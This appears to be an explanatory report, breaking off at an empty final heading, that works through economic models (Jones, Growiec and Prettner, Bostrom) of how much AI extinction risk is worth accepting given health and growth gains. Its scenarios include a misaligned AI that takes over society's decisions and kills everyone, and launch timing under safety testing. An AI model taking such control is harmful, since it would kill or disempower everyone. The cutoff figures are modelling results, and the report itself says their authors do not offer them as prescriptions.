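# How AI's health benefits change the extinction risk worth accepting, for one country and for the world

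## The question and the argument in outline

Several economists and philosophers have modelled the decision to build advanced AI as a gamble. With some probability, the AI causes human extinction. Otherwise, incomes grow far faster than they do now, and better medicine lets people live longer. The modellers want to know how high the probability of extinction could be before the gamble stopped being worth taking.

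The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls this the Oppenheimer Question. Jones (2025) asks lecture audiences to suppose that AI will raise economic growth to 10% a year if nothing goes wrong, but carries a small one-time chance of killing everyone. He then asks whether they would accept a 1% chance, or a 10% chance. The answer depends heavily on how much AI improves health. In one case in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), the acceptable risk rose from about 5% to 29% once he assumed that AI would also halve the death rate. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) counted only years of life, assumed a far larger medical gain, and arrived at an acceptable risk of 97%. According to SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones regards his results as neither predictions nor prescriptions.

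If health matters this much, it also matters whose health is counted. A government deciding how fast its AI industry should move may think mainly of its own citizens. Someone deciding for the whole world would also have to consider countries where disease kills people younger, and might therefore want AI sooner. This report examines whether that conclusion follows.

### The risk cutoff

Jones strips the decision down as far as it will go. AI arrives once. With probability δ everyone dies immediately, and with probability 1 − δ everyone gets faster growth and perhaps a longer life. The alternative is a world without advanced AI that carries on as before. Partial catastrophes do not appear, and neither do futures in which people survive under the permanent control of a hostile AI. (Many writers use "existential risk" for that wider family of disasters. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a paper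 on how extinction risk affects discounting, separates the two terms, and only extinction is at issue here.)

Call welfare without AI U₀ and welfare with successful AI U₁, and let extinction count as zero. Going ahead is better on average when (1 − δ) × U₁ is larger than U₀. The risk cutoff is the value of δ at which the two sides are equal, so it is the highest one-time probability of extinction at which a given decision-maker would still go ahead:

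risk cutoff = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with successful AI)

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a simple example. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, successful AI would raise that to 60, and nothing else matters. The highest extinction risk worth accepting is then 1 − 40/60, or one third, because at that risk people can expect 40 years with or without AI. A 20% risk is worth accepting because it leaves the average person 0.8 × 60 = 48 expected years, while a 50% risk leaves only 30.

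The cutoff depends only on the ratio of U₀ to U₁, so going from 20 years to 30 would also give one third. The number of people doesn't affect the cutoff, because each additional person could gain from success and could die in a catastrophe, and so increases U₀ and U₁ by the same proportion. A world of eight billion people and an island of eight thousand therefore have the same cutoff if their prospects are the same.

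### What goes into welfare

In the small case welfare was just a count of years. The published models put more into it.

The mortality rate is the share of people who die in a year from causes other than an AI catastrophe. If it stays constant as people age (in reality it climbs steeply), life expectancy is one divided by the rate, so 1% a year means 100 years and 0.5% means 200. Remaining life expectancy is the average number of further years people already alive can expect. Bostrom's figure of 40 years is global life expectancy at birth, about 73, minus the median age of the world's population, a little over 30. At a constant rate, 40 remaining years correspond to 2.5% mortality and 60 years to about 1.7%, a fall of one third. When only undiscounted years matter, the cutoff equals the proportional fall in mortality, so it is also one third.

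An extra thousand dollars does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Economists measure how quickly the benefit shrinks by the curvature of utility, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of benefit, without limit. When γ is above 1, the benefit has a ceiling. With γ at 2 and Jones's other figures, a year of life at today's average American consumption has a value of 6, a year at twice that consumption has a value of 6.5, and a year of limitless consumption has a value of 7. Unlimited wealth therefore improves a year by one sixth, whereas doubling the length of life doubles the number of years. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Growiec and Prettner, has the same dividing line. When γ is above 1, the planner in their model tolerates very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth. When γ is 1 or below, the planner tolerates much more risk,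 and the amount depends on growth.

The score of 6 comes from what people and governments pay for safety. Suppose 100 people each face a 1% chance of death, and each would pay $100,000 to eliminate that risk. Together they would pay $10 million and prevent one death on average. This $10 million is the value of a statistical life, the amount a society spends, or would spend, to prevent one expected death. US federal agencies use roughly this figure when they write health and safety rules, according to Stanford GSB (2026). Each person's $100,000 is more than a year's GDP per person, as Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*. Spread over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live, $10 million comes to $250,000 a year. Jones divides that by average consumption of about $40,000 to get the value of a life-year, roughly six years' worth of consumption.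 The higher this value, the more people stand to lose by risking their lives for higher incomes, and the lower the cutoff when income is all that AI offers.

Discounting means giving less weight to years further in the future. It comes partly from impatience and partly from mortality, since a benefit due in 50 years is worth less to someone who may not be alive to enjoy it. *The Paradox of Doom* draws on an older result by the economist Olivier Blanchard, in which mortality alone produces discounting at a steady rate. Births lower the rate, because new people will be around to enjoy the later years. Jones's effective discount rate is therefore impatience minus the birth rate plus the mortality rate. If births are left out and impatience is 3% a year, the rate in the 40-to-60-year case is 5.5% without AI and about 4.7% with it, and the cutoff drops from one third to about 15%. The cutoff drops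 because the extra years come late, when they count for less, while extinction would take away the near ones as well.

The acceptable risk also depends on which people count. On a person-affecting view, as the term is used here, only people who exist now matter. On an impersonal view, people who would exist later matter too, and there could be a great many of them. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Bostrom's earlier estimate that a humanity spread across space could eventually support far more than 10²³ lives.

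Counting future people can lower the cutoff drastically. Suppose that, if humanity survives, future people will live a combined 10,000 years for every person alive today, with or without AI. The totals per person become 10,040 years without AI and 10,060 with it, and the cutoff falls from one third to 0.2%. It falls much less if AI would lengthen those future lives as well. Bostrom's 2026 paper takes the person-affecting view throughout, although he said in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not defend it as the correct view all things considered. The planner in Jones's 2023 paper does count people born later, at a discount.

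### The global planner and the developer country

A developer country is one whose firms or government decide how fast advanced AI arrives. A global planner is an imagined decision-maker who counts every life-year equally, no matter where the person lives. The planner's choices provide a standard against which to compare what actual countries do.

The global planner here counts all lives equally. This has to be assumed, because the usual money measures value lives differently across countries. Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a discussion of Jones's work on safety spending, notes that estimates of the value of a statistical life are about half as large for Europe as for the United States, in line with the difference in income. A planner who used that measure for the poorest countries would count their citizens' lives at a small fraction of an American's.

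Both decision-makers can use the same formula for the cutoff. A developer country that considers only its own residents applies it to their prospects with and without AI, and the planner applies it to everyone's. Counting people abroad adds both to the lives AI could save and to the lives a catastrophe would take, so the larger population alone doesn't raise the planner's cutoff. If people at home and abroad would all go from 40 remaining years to 60, both cutoffs are one third. The planner's cutoff is higher than the country's only if people abroad would gain proportionately more than people at home, and it is lower if they would gain less.

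A social planner can be more cautious than a single developer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers in a winner-takes-all race. The leader weighs only its own ruin against the prize, while the planner counts the ruin of both and so requires a larger prize before deploying. Anyone arguing for speed on the world's behalf therefore has to show that the world beyond the developer countries has an unusually large amount to gain.

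One could show that using income. Jones observes that very poor people might accept more risk than rich ones, because a rise in living standards is worth more to them. This report examines an argument based on health instead.

### The six premises

1. A life lost to extinction counts the same as a life lost to disease. Jones's planner treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, since each person's chance of dying is one in ten in both cases. He acknowledges that many people feel the two are not alike. Chevalier puts the assumption as a sum, in which the cost of losing all human life is the cost of losing each individual life, added up. This is what allows medical gains and extinction risk to go into a single calculation.

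2. AI will lower mortality substantially. Jones supposes that the rate halves. Bostrom supposes that everyone comes to face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which, held constant, would mean a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Both men feed these figures into their models as assumptions.

3. The avertable deaths fall mainly in poorer countries. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest nations, on Bostrom's account. The gap narrows a good deal when he compares the remaining years of people already alive, because poorer populations are younger, but it does not close. The planner's case for a higher cutoff rests on this difference between populations.

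4. The treatments will reach those countries. A new drug saves nobody in a place where no clinic stocks it. What matters is a country's health reach, meaning the share of an AI-enabled fall in mortality that its population actually receives. Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development* examines what holds poorer countries back under the headings of geography, state institutions and trade, and considers how AI might interact with each.

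5. No safer route gives the same gains. If ordinary medical research, or AI tools too limited to threaten anyone, could prevent the same deaths, then a planner would have much less reason to accept a risk of extinction for their sake. Bostrom grants that effective anti-aging therapies from some other source could push the best launch date back considerably.

6. Developer countries leave these foreign lives out of their choice. Bostrom remarked in the online discussion that voters and governments care relatively little about people now living in other countries. Chevalier makes a related point about safety spending, that what the United States has paid to save some American lives is a poor guide to what it would pay to save lives everywhere. If governments already gave foreign lives full weight, their choice and the planner's would coincide.

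The conclusion is that a global planner should want faster AI development than countries choose.

That claim is about speed, whereas the cutoff is about whether to go ahead at all. The argument connects the two through the losses caused by waiting. Bostrom assumes that a launch becomes less dangerous over time as safety research advances, while people keep dying of ordinary causes (about 170,000 a day worldwide). Each year of delay therefore makes a launch somewhat safer, but some people die whom successful AI would have saved. A decision-maker who sees a larger proportional loss in each year of delay will stop waiting earlier, when the remaining risk of extinction is still higher. According to the argument, the global planner sees a larger proportional loss than the developer countries do.

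## How lower mortality raises the cutoff in Jones's model

The rise in acceptable risk from about 5% to 29% comes from a model in Jones's 2023 working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*. The model is simple enough to work through by hand, and doing so shows where its large numbers come from and which assumptions they depend on.

### How the model adds up welfare

Jones starts with a population of N₀ people. Each year a share m of the population dies and new people arrive at a rate b, so the population grows by b − m a year. Consumption per person, c, grows by g a year. Every year that somebody lives adds an amount u(c) to the total, which is the benefit of a year of life at that level of consumption. Impatience reduces the weight of later years at a rate ρ. Welfare is the sum over everyone alive at every date from now on:

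U = ∫ e^(−ρt) × N(t) × u(c(t)) dt

The benefit of a year has the form

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ)

where γ is the curvature of utility. When γ is above 1, the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as people get richer, so a year of life can never be worth more than ū. Jones chooses ū to match his value of a life-year, which is 6. If γ is 2 and today's consumption is set at 1, then ū has to be 7, and the benefit of a year is simply 7 − 1/c.

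All the rates are constant, so the infinite sum has an exact answer. A benefit of 1 a year whose weight shrinks by 2% a year adds up to 1/0.02, or 50. In Jones's model the weight of future years shrinks at the effective discount rate, ρ − b + m, and the full solution is

U(g, m) = N₀ū/(ρ − b + m) + [N₀c₀^(1−γ)/(1 − γ)] × 1/(ρ − b + m + (γ − 1)g)

This looks forbidding, but most of it disappears once the numbers go in. Jones sets impatience minus the birth rate, ρ − b, at 1% a year. With γ at 2, welfare for each person in the starting population is

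U(g, m) = 7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g)

The first term is the welfare people would have if their consumption were unlimited from the first day. The second term is the welfare they lose because their consumption is limited. Growth appears only in the second term, so faster growth can at most eliminate that loss. Mortality appears in both terms, and lowering it raises the total.

AI changes both g and m, at the price of a one-time probability of extinction. Using the subscript 0 for the world without AI, the risk cutoff is

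1 − U(g₀, m₀)/U(g_AI, m_AI)

### Jones's results

Jones assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year, about the American average over the past 150 years, and mortality is 1% a year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, a case he calls a singularity. Mortality either stays at 1% or falls to 0.5%. His cutoffs are as follows.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, same mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
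|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The top row, where γ is 1.01, is close to log utility, the case where γ equals 1. Utility still has a ceiling at 1.01, but a very high one. A year of infinite consumption would be worth nearly 18 times as much as a year at today's American average, whereas at γ = 2 it would be worth only a sixth more. That is why a planner with γ at 1.01 would accept a 93% risk of extinction for infinite consumption, and a planner with γ at 2 would accept only 7%. If γ were 1 or below, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption. Jones finds this result unappealing and notes that a large economic literature concentrates on values above 1.

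In the lower two rows, growth by itself justifies very little risk. Going from 10% growth to infinite consumption hardly raises the cutoff. But halving mortality multiplies it by about six when γ is 2 and by about fourteen when γ is 3.

These figures come from the working paper. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the final version as Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*, and other accounts from that year onwards are consistent with the working paper's table. In May 2024, SIEPR quoted Jones as saying that halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 4% to "25 percent or even more". A later paper quotes the journal version's conclusion about diminishing returns to consumption in the same words as the working paper.

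### Separating health from growth

The case with γ at 2 is the easiest to take apart. Without AI, welfare is

7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 350 − 25 = 325

If AI raises growth to 10% and leaves mortality alone, welfare is

7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7

Growth has removed two thirds of the 25 points that people were losing to limited consumption, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Infinite consumption would remove the remaining third and raise welfare to 350. The cutoff would then be 7.1%, the highest that economic growth can produce if the death rate stays the same.

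If AI also halves mortality, welfare is

7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 466.7 − 8.7 = 458.0

and the cutoff is 1 − 325/458.0, or 29.0%.

Jones does not report results for AI that improves health but leaves growth at 2%. Under his formula, welfare would be 438.1 and the cutoff about 25.8%. Most of the 29% cutoff therefore comes from the fall in mortality, and the extraordinary growth adds only about three percentage points.

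The 25.8% is easy to account for. Halving mortality lowers the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, a fall of one quarter, and a quarter is what the cutoff would be if consumption stayed flat. The extra 0.8 points arise because consumption is still growing at 2%, so the years that people gain are richer than the ones they already had. As a rule of thumb, the part of the cutoff due to health is

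(fall in mortality)/(effective discount rate without AI)

The result is almost the same at other values of γ. With halved mortality and no extra growth, the cutoff is about 28% in the near-log case and 25% when γ is 3. Economists disagree about γ, and its value greatly affects how much growth is worth but has little effect on how much health is worth.

Cutting mortality by less than half would also raise the cutoff substantially. If AI brought 10% growth and cut mortality by only a tenth, the cutoff would be about 9.7%, twice what growth alone justifies. Cutting the death rate by a tenth therefore raises the acceptable risk by roughly as much as increasing economic growth from 2% to 10%. With a cut of a quarter, the cutoff would be 17%, and with no deaths from ordinary causes, it would be 53%. It would not be higher because Jones still discounts the future by 1% a year, which limits the present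 value of even an endless life.

### Why consumption has a ceiling and years of life do not

Jones's paper starts with a simpler model that shows why extra consumption is a weak reason for taking risks. In it, society decides how many years to run a dangerous AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone.

Suppose a year of life is worth v years of consumption. Running the AI for one more year then lowers expected welfare by 1% of v and raises it by 10% of a year's consumption, so it is worth doing if v is below 10. In the United States v is about 6 today, so society should switch the AI on. But v rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. Eventually v reaches 10, and society should then switch the AI off.

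How soon that happens depends on γ. With log utility, v rises so slowly that consumption would have to grow 55-fold first, which would take 40 years and carry a total extinction risk of one in three. With γ at 2, consumption would have to rise by only 57%, so society would stop after four and a half years, having accepted a total risk of 4%. If the AI carried a 2% chance of extinction each year instead of 1%, the break-even value of v would be 5. Today's v is already 6, so society should never switch the AI on, even with log utility.

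Extra years of life do not lose their value in this way. If a person lives to 200 instead of 100, each of the extra hundred years adds to Jones's sum the full benefit of a year at the person's consumption at that time. Only discounting makes the later years count for less. Each added year is worth more when people are richer.

Longer lives also offset extinction risk directly, because medicine and extinction both change how long people can expect to live. Jones describes the two as being "in the same units". If the yearly rate of extinction risk is a constant δ and the yearly rate of death from other causes is m, a person's chance of being alive after T years is e^(−(δ+m)T), so only the sum of the two rates matters. Someone who faces a 1% yearly chance of dying from disease or accident has the same prospects as someone who faces 0.5% from disease or accident and 0.5% from AI. If AI lowers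 ordinary mortality by more than it adds in extinction risk, everyone's chance of survival goes up.

This result depends on treating the 150th year of a life as at least as worthwhile as the 30th. Anyone who thinks very long lives would become tedious, or that reaching 80 matters more than going from 120 to 200, would want a lower cutoff. The model also takes the probability of extinction as given, whereas *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) considers paying to reduce it.

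### What halving mortality means in the model

Halving the death rate has a much larger effect in Jones's model than it would in reality. His death rate is the same at every age, so halving it raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and more than a fifth of people would live beyond 300. Real death rates rise with age, so a drug that halved them at every age would add far fewer than 100 years to life expectancy and would still leave very few people alive at 120. Jones calls the doubling "a large change". His 29% is therefore the cutoff for an AI that doubles life expectancy, and an AI that improved medicine as much as antibiotics did would justify accepting much less risk.

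A starting death rate of 1% is also low, since people alive today have 40 years left on average, which corresponds to a rate of 2.5%. If AI halved that rate, giving them 80 years, and Jones's other figures stayed the same, the cutoff would be about 40% rather than 29%. Halving a high death rate reduces it by more than halving a low one, while the 1% from impatience and births does not change, so the effective discount rate falls by a larger proportion. This matters to the case for a global planner, because the same proportional improvement in health can justify more risk in a population with higher mortality. The effect comes entirely from discounting and would disappear if all future years counted equally.

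Jones's result is also affected by his assumption that the birth rate is constant, meaning each living person has the same number of children per year however long people live. When mortality falls by half a percentage point, the population grows half a percentage point faster each year from then on. After a century there are about 65% more people than there would have been without AI, and the planner counts their welfare too. Some of the 29% could therefore reflect extra people rather than longer lives.

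Jones recognises the problem and answers it with a separate example. Suppose that N people are born each year whatever happens, that each lives for a fixed number of years, LE, and that consumption never changes. With no discounting, welfare is

(1 − δ) × N × LE × u(c)

If AI doubles LE, a planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 50%. The population still doubles in the long run, but only because people live twice as long, as there are no additional births. The example shows that large cutoffs do not require a population that grows forever. It does not show how much of the 29% survives without the extra births, because it drops discounting at the same time, and dropping discounting pushes the cutoff up. (In the main model, when Jones brings the effective discount rate close to zero, halved mortality justifies risks above 90%.)

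We can isolate the effect of births by keeping Jones's discounting and growth and changing only the births. He specifies the difference between impatience and the birth rate, but not the size of each. Suppose the birth rate is 1% a year, just enough to replace deaths in the world without AI, and impatience is 2%. If the yearly number of births stayed fixed while mortality halved, the cutoff would be about 21%, so roughly 8 of the 29 percentage points in Jones's cutoff come from additional people. If births were zero and impatience were 1%, his formula would still give 29%, but all of it would come from people already alive. The extra births raise his figure somewhat, but even without them the cutoff is several times higher than growth alone could justify.

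### A model in which almost no risk is acceptable

*The Economics of p(doom)* (revised April 2026), by Growiec and Prettner, reaches a much more cautious conclusion. It considers an AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people and that takes over society's most important decisions. If the AI's goals match human interests, and people can still correct them when circumstances change, the economy grows at a rate set by the accumulation of computers and robots, perhaps 30% a year. If its goals are wrong from the start, everyone dies immediately. If its goals start out good but nobody can correct them later, extinction comes after a delay. Without the takeover, growth continues at 1.75% a year.

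Their planner, with a γ of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3% a year, would accept at most a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028%, but the table and the later discussion show that 0.28% is correct.) If extinction were certain to come eventually, she would go ahead only if it were at least 196 years away. If the yearly danger rose steadily as consumption grew, she would never go ahead. The acceptable risk of immediate extinction falls to about 0.001% with γ at 2 and rises to 45% with log utility.

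None of their scenarios allows AI to lengthen individual lives. Their equations include the probability that humanity as a whole survives, but do not represent ordinary deaths separately. They come closest in a short discussion of extensions, where they observe that AI might reduce the risk of extinction from other causes, such as pandemics or nuclear war. They describe this as equivalent to Jones's exercise and agree that it would make the gamble more attractive, but they expect the effect to be small because they estimate that the danger from AI is several orders of magnitude greater than those other risks.

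That reasoning is sound for extinction risks but does not apply to ordinary mortality. Growiec and Prettner cite figures that put the yearly chance of extinction from other causes well below 0.1%, so AI could not lower it by much. The yearly chance that a given person will die is 1% in Jones's model and higher for the average person in the real world. A planner who cares about individual lives therefore has much more to gain from reducing ordinary mortality. Growiec and Prettner also say that their results hold for a growing population only if the decision about AI leaves population growth unchanged, and longer lives would change it.

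Growiec and Prettner's cutoff is only 0.28% partly because they leave out health gains, and partly because they value a year of life much more highly than Jones does. Jones's own model gives a cutoff of about 10% with γ at 1.5 and no change in mortality, so the missing health gains can't explain the whole gap. Jones bases the value of life on what people and governments pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner instead assume that life has zero value at a bare subsistence level of consumption, and their published results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level. With γ at 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. That would correspond to a value of a statistical life near $700 million, instead of $10 million, if converted the way Jones converts American figures.

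The table below shows their baseline case recalculated with either assumption changed. Only the 0.28% is their own result. Lower mortality here means a fall of half a percentage point, as in Jones's model. This lowers the discount rate from 3% to 2.5%.

| | Life-year worth about 430 years of consumption | Life-year worth 6 years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality unchanged | 0.28% | 16% |
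| Mortality half a point lower | 17% | 30% |

Either change alone raises the cutoff from a fraction of a percent to about one in six, and both together raise it to 30%, close to Jones's figure. The planner's welfare function in *The Economics of p(doom)* does not treat the end of humanity as worse than the same number of separate deaths, though that judgement might be used to defend a very high value of life. Even with the paper's very high value of life, a modest fall in mortality would raise the acceptable risk about sixtyfold, as the lower left cell shows.

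## Life expectancy as the measure in Bostrom's models of launch and delay

Jones's cutoffs depend on the value of a year of life and on how steeply later years are discounted. Bostrom's working paper starts with a simpler model that uses neither. In it, a year of life counts the same whenever it comes, and the goal is to give people alive today as many years as possible. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to operating on a patient with severe heart disease. The operation could kill the patient, but without it the disease will do so before long. The patient could also wait for a better surgeon, and most of the paper is about how long humanity should wait before launching.

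### Launching now or never

Suppose first that the only options are to launch superintelligence today or never. If a successful launch would raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, the risk cutoff is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. The example of a rise to only 60 years, where the cutoff is one third, could describe a world where medicine improved but people still aged.

Bostrom then allows life to become better as well as longer. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly mortality rates before and after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. The formula becomes

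risk cutoff = 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

In the 60-year case, the cutoff rises from 33.3% to 66.7% if each year is twice as good, and to 93.3% if each year is ten times as good. In the 1,400-year case, the same improvements raise it only from 97.1% to 98.6% and 99.7%, respectively. These quality weights have no upper limit. In Jones's model with γ at 2, wealth alone could never double the value of a year, so a doubling would have to come from something such as freedom from pain and illness.

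Some readers took the 97% as a risk that Bostrom thought humanity should accept. He replied that this reading would be highly misleading. The figure is only the risk below which, on the model's assumptions, a launch raises life expectancy. The model leaves out how gains and losses fall on different people, and it treats the thousandth year of a life as worth as much as the fiftieth, so he went on to build more complicated models. The misreading is understandable, though, since the 97.1% appears under the heading "Acceptable AI-risk" in Bostrom's paper.

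### When waiting is worthwhile

Suppose the launch can be delayed, and safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe, p, in the meantime. People die at rate m₀ until the launch and at rate m₁ after a successful one. If the launch happens today, people live another (1 − p)/m₁ years on average. Waiting a year changes this average in three ways.

- A share m₀ of the population dies during the year. A launch today would have given each of them a long life with probability 1 − p, so the loss is m₀(1 − p)/m₁ years per person.
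- The launch becomes safer. If p falls by an amount Δ, the gain is about Δ/m₁ years per person.
- People live through one more ordinary year before they face the gamble, which is a gain of about one year.

Multiplying all three by m₁ gives a simple rule. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

yearly fall in p > m₀(1 − p) − m₁

With m₀ at 1/40, m₁ at 1/1,400 and p at 20%, the right-hand side is 0.0193, so waiting is worthwhile if each year of delay lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than about 1.9 percentage points. At a risk of 5%, the threshold rises to about 2.3 points, because the people who die while waiting would have been more likely to survive a launch.

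The rule agrees with the mathematics in Bostrom's appendix. He assumes that safety work removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk each year, so that p = p₀e^(−rt), where p₀ is the risk today. The yearly fall in p is then r × p. Setting this equal to the threshold gives the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

launch risk = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the launch risk is 18.6%. A risk that starts at 20% takes 8.1 months to fall to 18.6%, which matches the delay Bostrom reports. If safety never improves, r is zero and the formula again gives the go/no-go cutoff of 97.1%.

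The delays below come from Bostrom's results for this undiscounted model. The last column follows from the formula.

| Risk removed each year | Delay from 5% risk | Delay from 20% risk | Delay from 50% risk | Delay from 80% risk | Launch risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
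| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

(One of his other entries looks like a slip. For a 95% starting risk and 1% yearly progress he gives 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.4.)

The delay that maximizes life expectancy is short when safety work goes very fast, because the launch soon becomes safe. It is also short when safety work goes very slowly, because waiting then reduces the risk so little that people alive today would live longer on average with an immediate launch, even at a very high risk. A short delay in the table can therefore correspond to a launch risk of 1% or of 69%.

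The results also depend on the assumption that successful AI would raise remaining life expectancy to 1,400 years. If it rose only to 60 years, the threshold at 20% risk would fall from 1.9 percentage points a year to 0.3, and the best delay with 10% yearly progress would increase from 8.1 months to almost 11 years.

Bostrom credits a simpler timing model that Binder published in 2021. In that model, the background danger is a constant yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity, and a successful launch removes it. The best time to launch is when the yearly percentage growth in the chance of success equals the background danger. If that danger is 0.1% a year and safety work removes 10% of the AI risk each year, the launch should wait until the AI risk is just under 1%. Replacing the 0.1% with a yearly mortality rate of 2.5% raises that threshold to 19%, almost the same as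 Bostrom's. Most of the difference between a cautious answer and a bold one therefore comes from counting ordinary deaths as a danger of waiting.

### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

Most of the 1,400 years lie in the distant future, so discounting removes much of their value. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and the highest acceptable extinction risk in the go/no-go model falls from 97% to 44%. If the risk is 20%, waiting is worthwhile when it lowers the risk by more than 1.3 points a year, compared with 1.9 without discounting.

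Bostrom first adds a higher quality of life to the model, then diminishing returns. The next table shows how each addition affects a single case in which safety work removes 10% of the risk each year.

| Model | From 5% risk | From 20% risk | From 50% risk | From 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | no delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discounting | no delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
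| 3% discounting, life twice as good after AI | no delay | no delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, with diminishing value of extra years | no delay | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The better life would be after AI, the shorter the optimal delay, because waiting postpones the improvement. If the improvement is large enough, discounting becomes a reason to launch sooner, since impatient people want the better years earlier. But with a 3% discount rate and 10% yearly safety progress, even an infinitely good life would not justify launching while the risk was above 34%, because people who waited a little longer would probably still get that life, and at a lower risk.

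Diminishing value means that ten extra years matter more to someone who would otherwise live another 30 than to someone who would otherwise live another 1,390. Bostrom models this by raising a person's discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74, a value he takes from studies in health economics. This corresponds to a curvature of 0.26, which applies to extra years of life, unlike Jones's γ, which applies to extra consumption. A life 35 times as long is then worth about 14 times as much. Without discounting or quality gains, the go/no-go cutoff would fall only from 97% to 93% in the 1,400-year case, and from 33% to 26% in the 60-year case.

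A curvature of 0.26 may be too low for gambles of this kind. Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. Yet someone with a curvature of 0.26 would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death for that doubling. Someone who would accept no more than 10% would have a curvature of about 0.85, and would accept at most a 42% risk even for 1,400 years. That curvature is well above the estimates Bostrom relies on, which range from 0.15 to 0.35. But no health study has offered its subjects a thousand extra years, so the acceptable risk in the 1,400-year case depends on how well those estimates apply to gains far larger than the ones studied.

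The risk that remains at launch can be large even with all these adjustments. In the last model in the table, if the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the launch comes after 8.4 years at a risk of 20.6%. If safety work removed half of the remaining risk each year, the launch would come after 3.6 years at a risk of 4.2%.

### Safety progress in stages and safety tests

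The models so far assume that safety improves at a steady pace. Bostrom thinks it will improve fastest just after developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), because researchers can then study the actual system under controlled conditions, instead of only weaker ones, and use it to help with their work. He expects progress to slow again once they have solved the easiest problems. He does not distinguish sharply between AGI and superintelligence.

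In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is available today, and safety work reduces the risk at an annual rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the following five years and 2% after that. The model keeps the earlier assumptions of a 3% discount rate, a better life after AI and diminishing value from extra years. In this model, the best choice is to launch immediately if the risk starts at 1%, and to pause for 3.6 months if it starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more.

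Pauses of 0.3, 1.3 and 6.3 years recur throughout Bostrom's results because the phases he assumes end at those times. Waiting is worthwhile during a fast phase and often stops being worthwhile when the next, slower phase begins. The finding that pauses should last months or a few years therefore reflects the schedule he chose. If the fast phase lasted three years, many of the best pauses would be about three years long. Substantial risk can also remain when a pause ends. For example, a pause of 1.3 years lowers an initial risk of 50% to 26%.

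Bostrom also lets the decision-maker choose how quickly AGI arrives. Suppose it would normally take five years, the risk today is 20%, and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year before AGI arrives. In his model the best course is to get AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which puts the launch 3.7 years earlier than it would have been by default. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on the fast phase of safety progress being equally productive whenever AGI arrives. If researchers need those five years to develop methods they will later apply to AGI, arriving early would make the fast phase less productive.

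In Bostrom's most elaborate model, nobody knows how dangerous the AI system is. Its starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. Researchers test the system each time safety work has removed another 20% of the risk, and its chance of failing the test equals its current risk. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would therefore pass four times out of five. The decision-maker launches sooner after passes and later after failures.

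In the scenario described above, with AGI available today, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. The average launch comes after 1.4 years if the system's true starting risk is 1%, and after 8.9 years if it is 99%. If progress in the five-year phase is 10% a year instead of 5%, testing brings the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing raises expected welfare in every scenario, but by at most 4%. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to the weak and infrequent tests he assumes, and points out that real tests could also guide safety research.

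### The death rate in the model and the actual death rate

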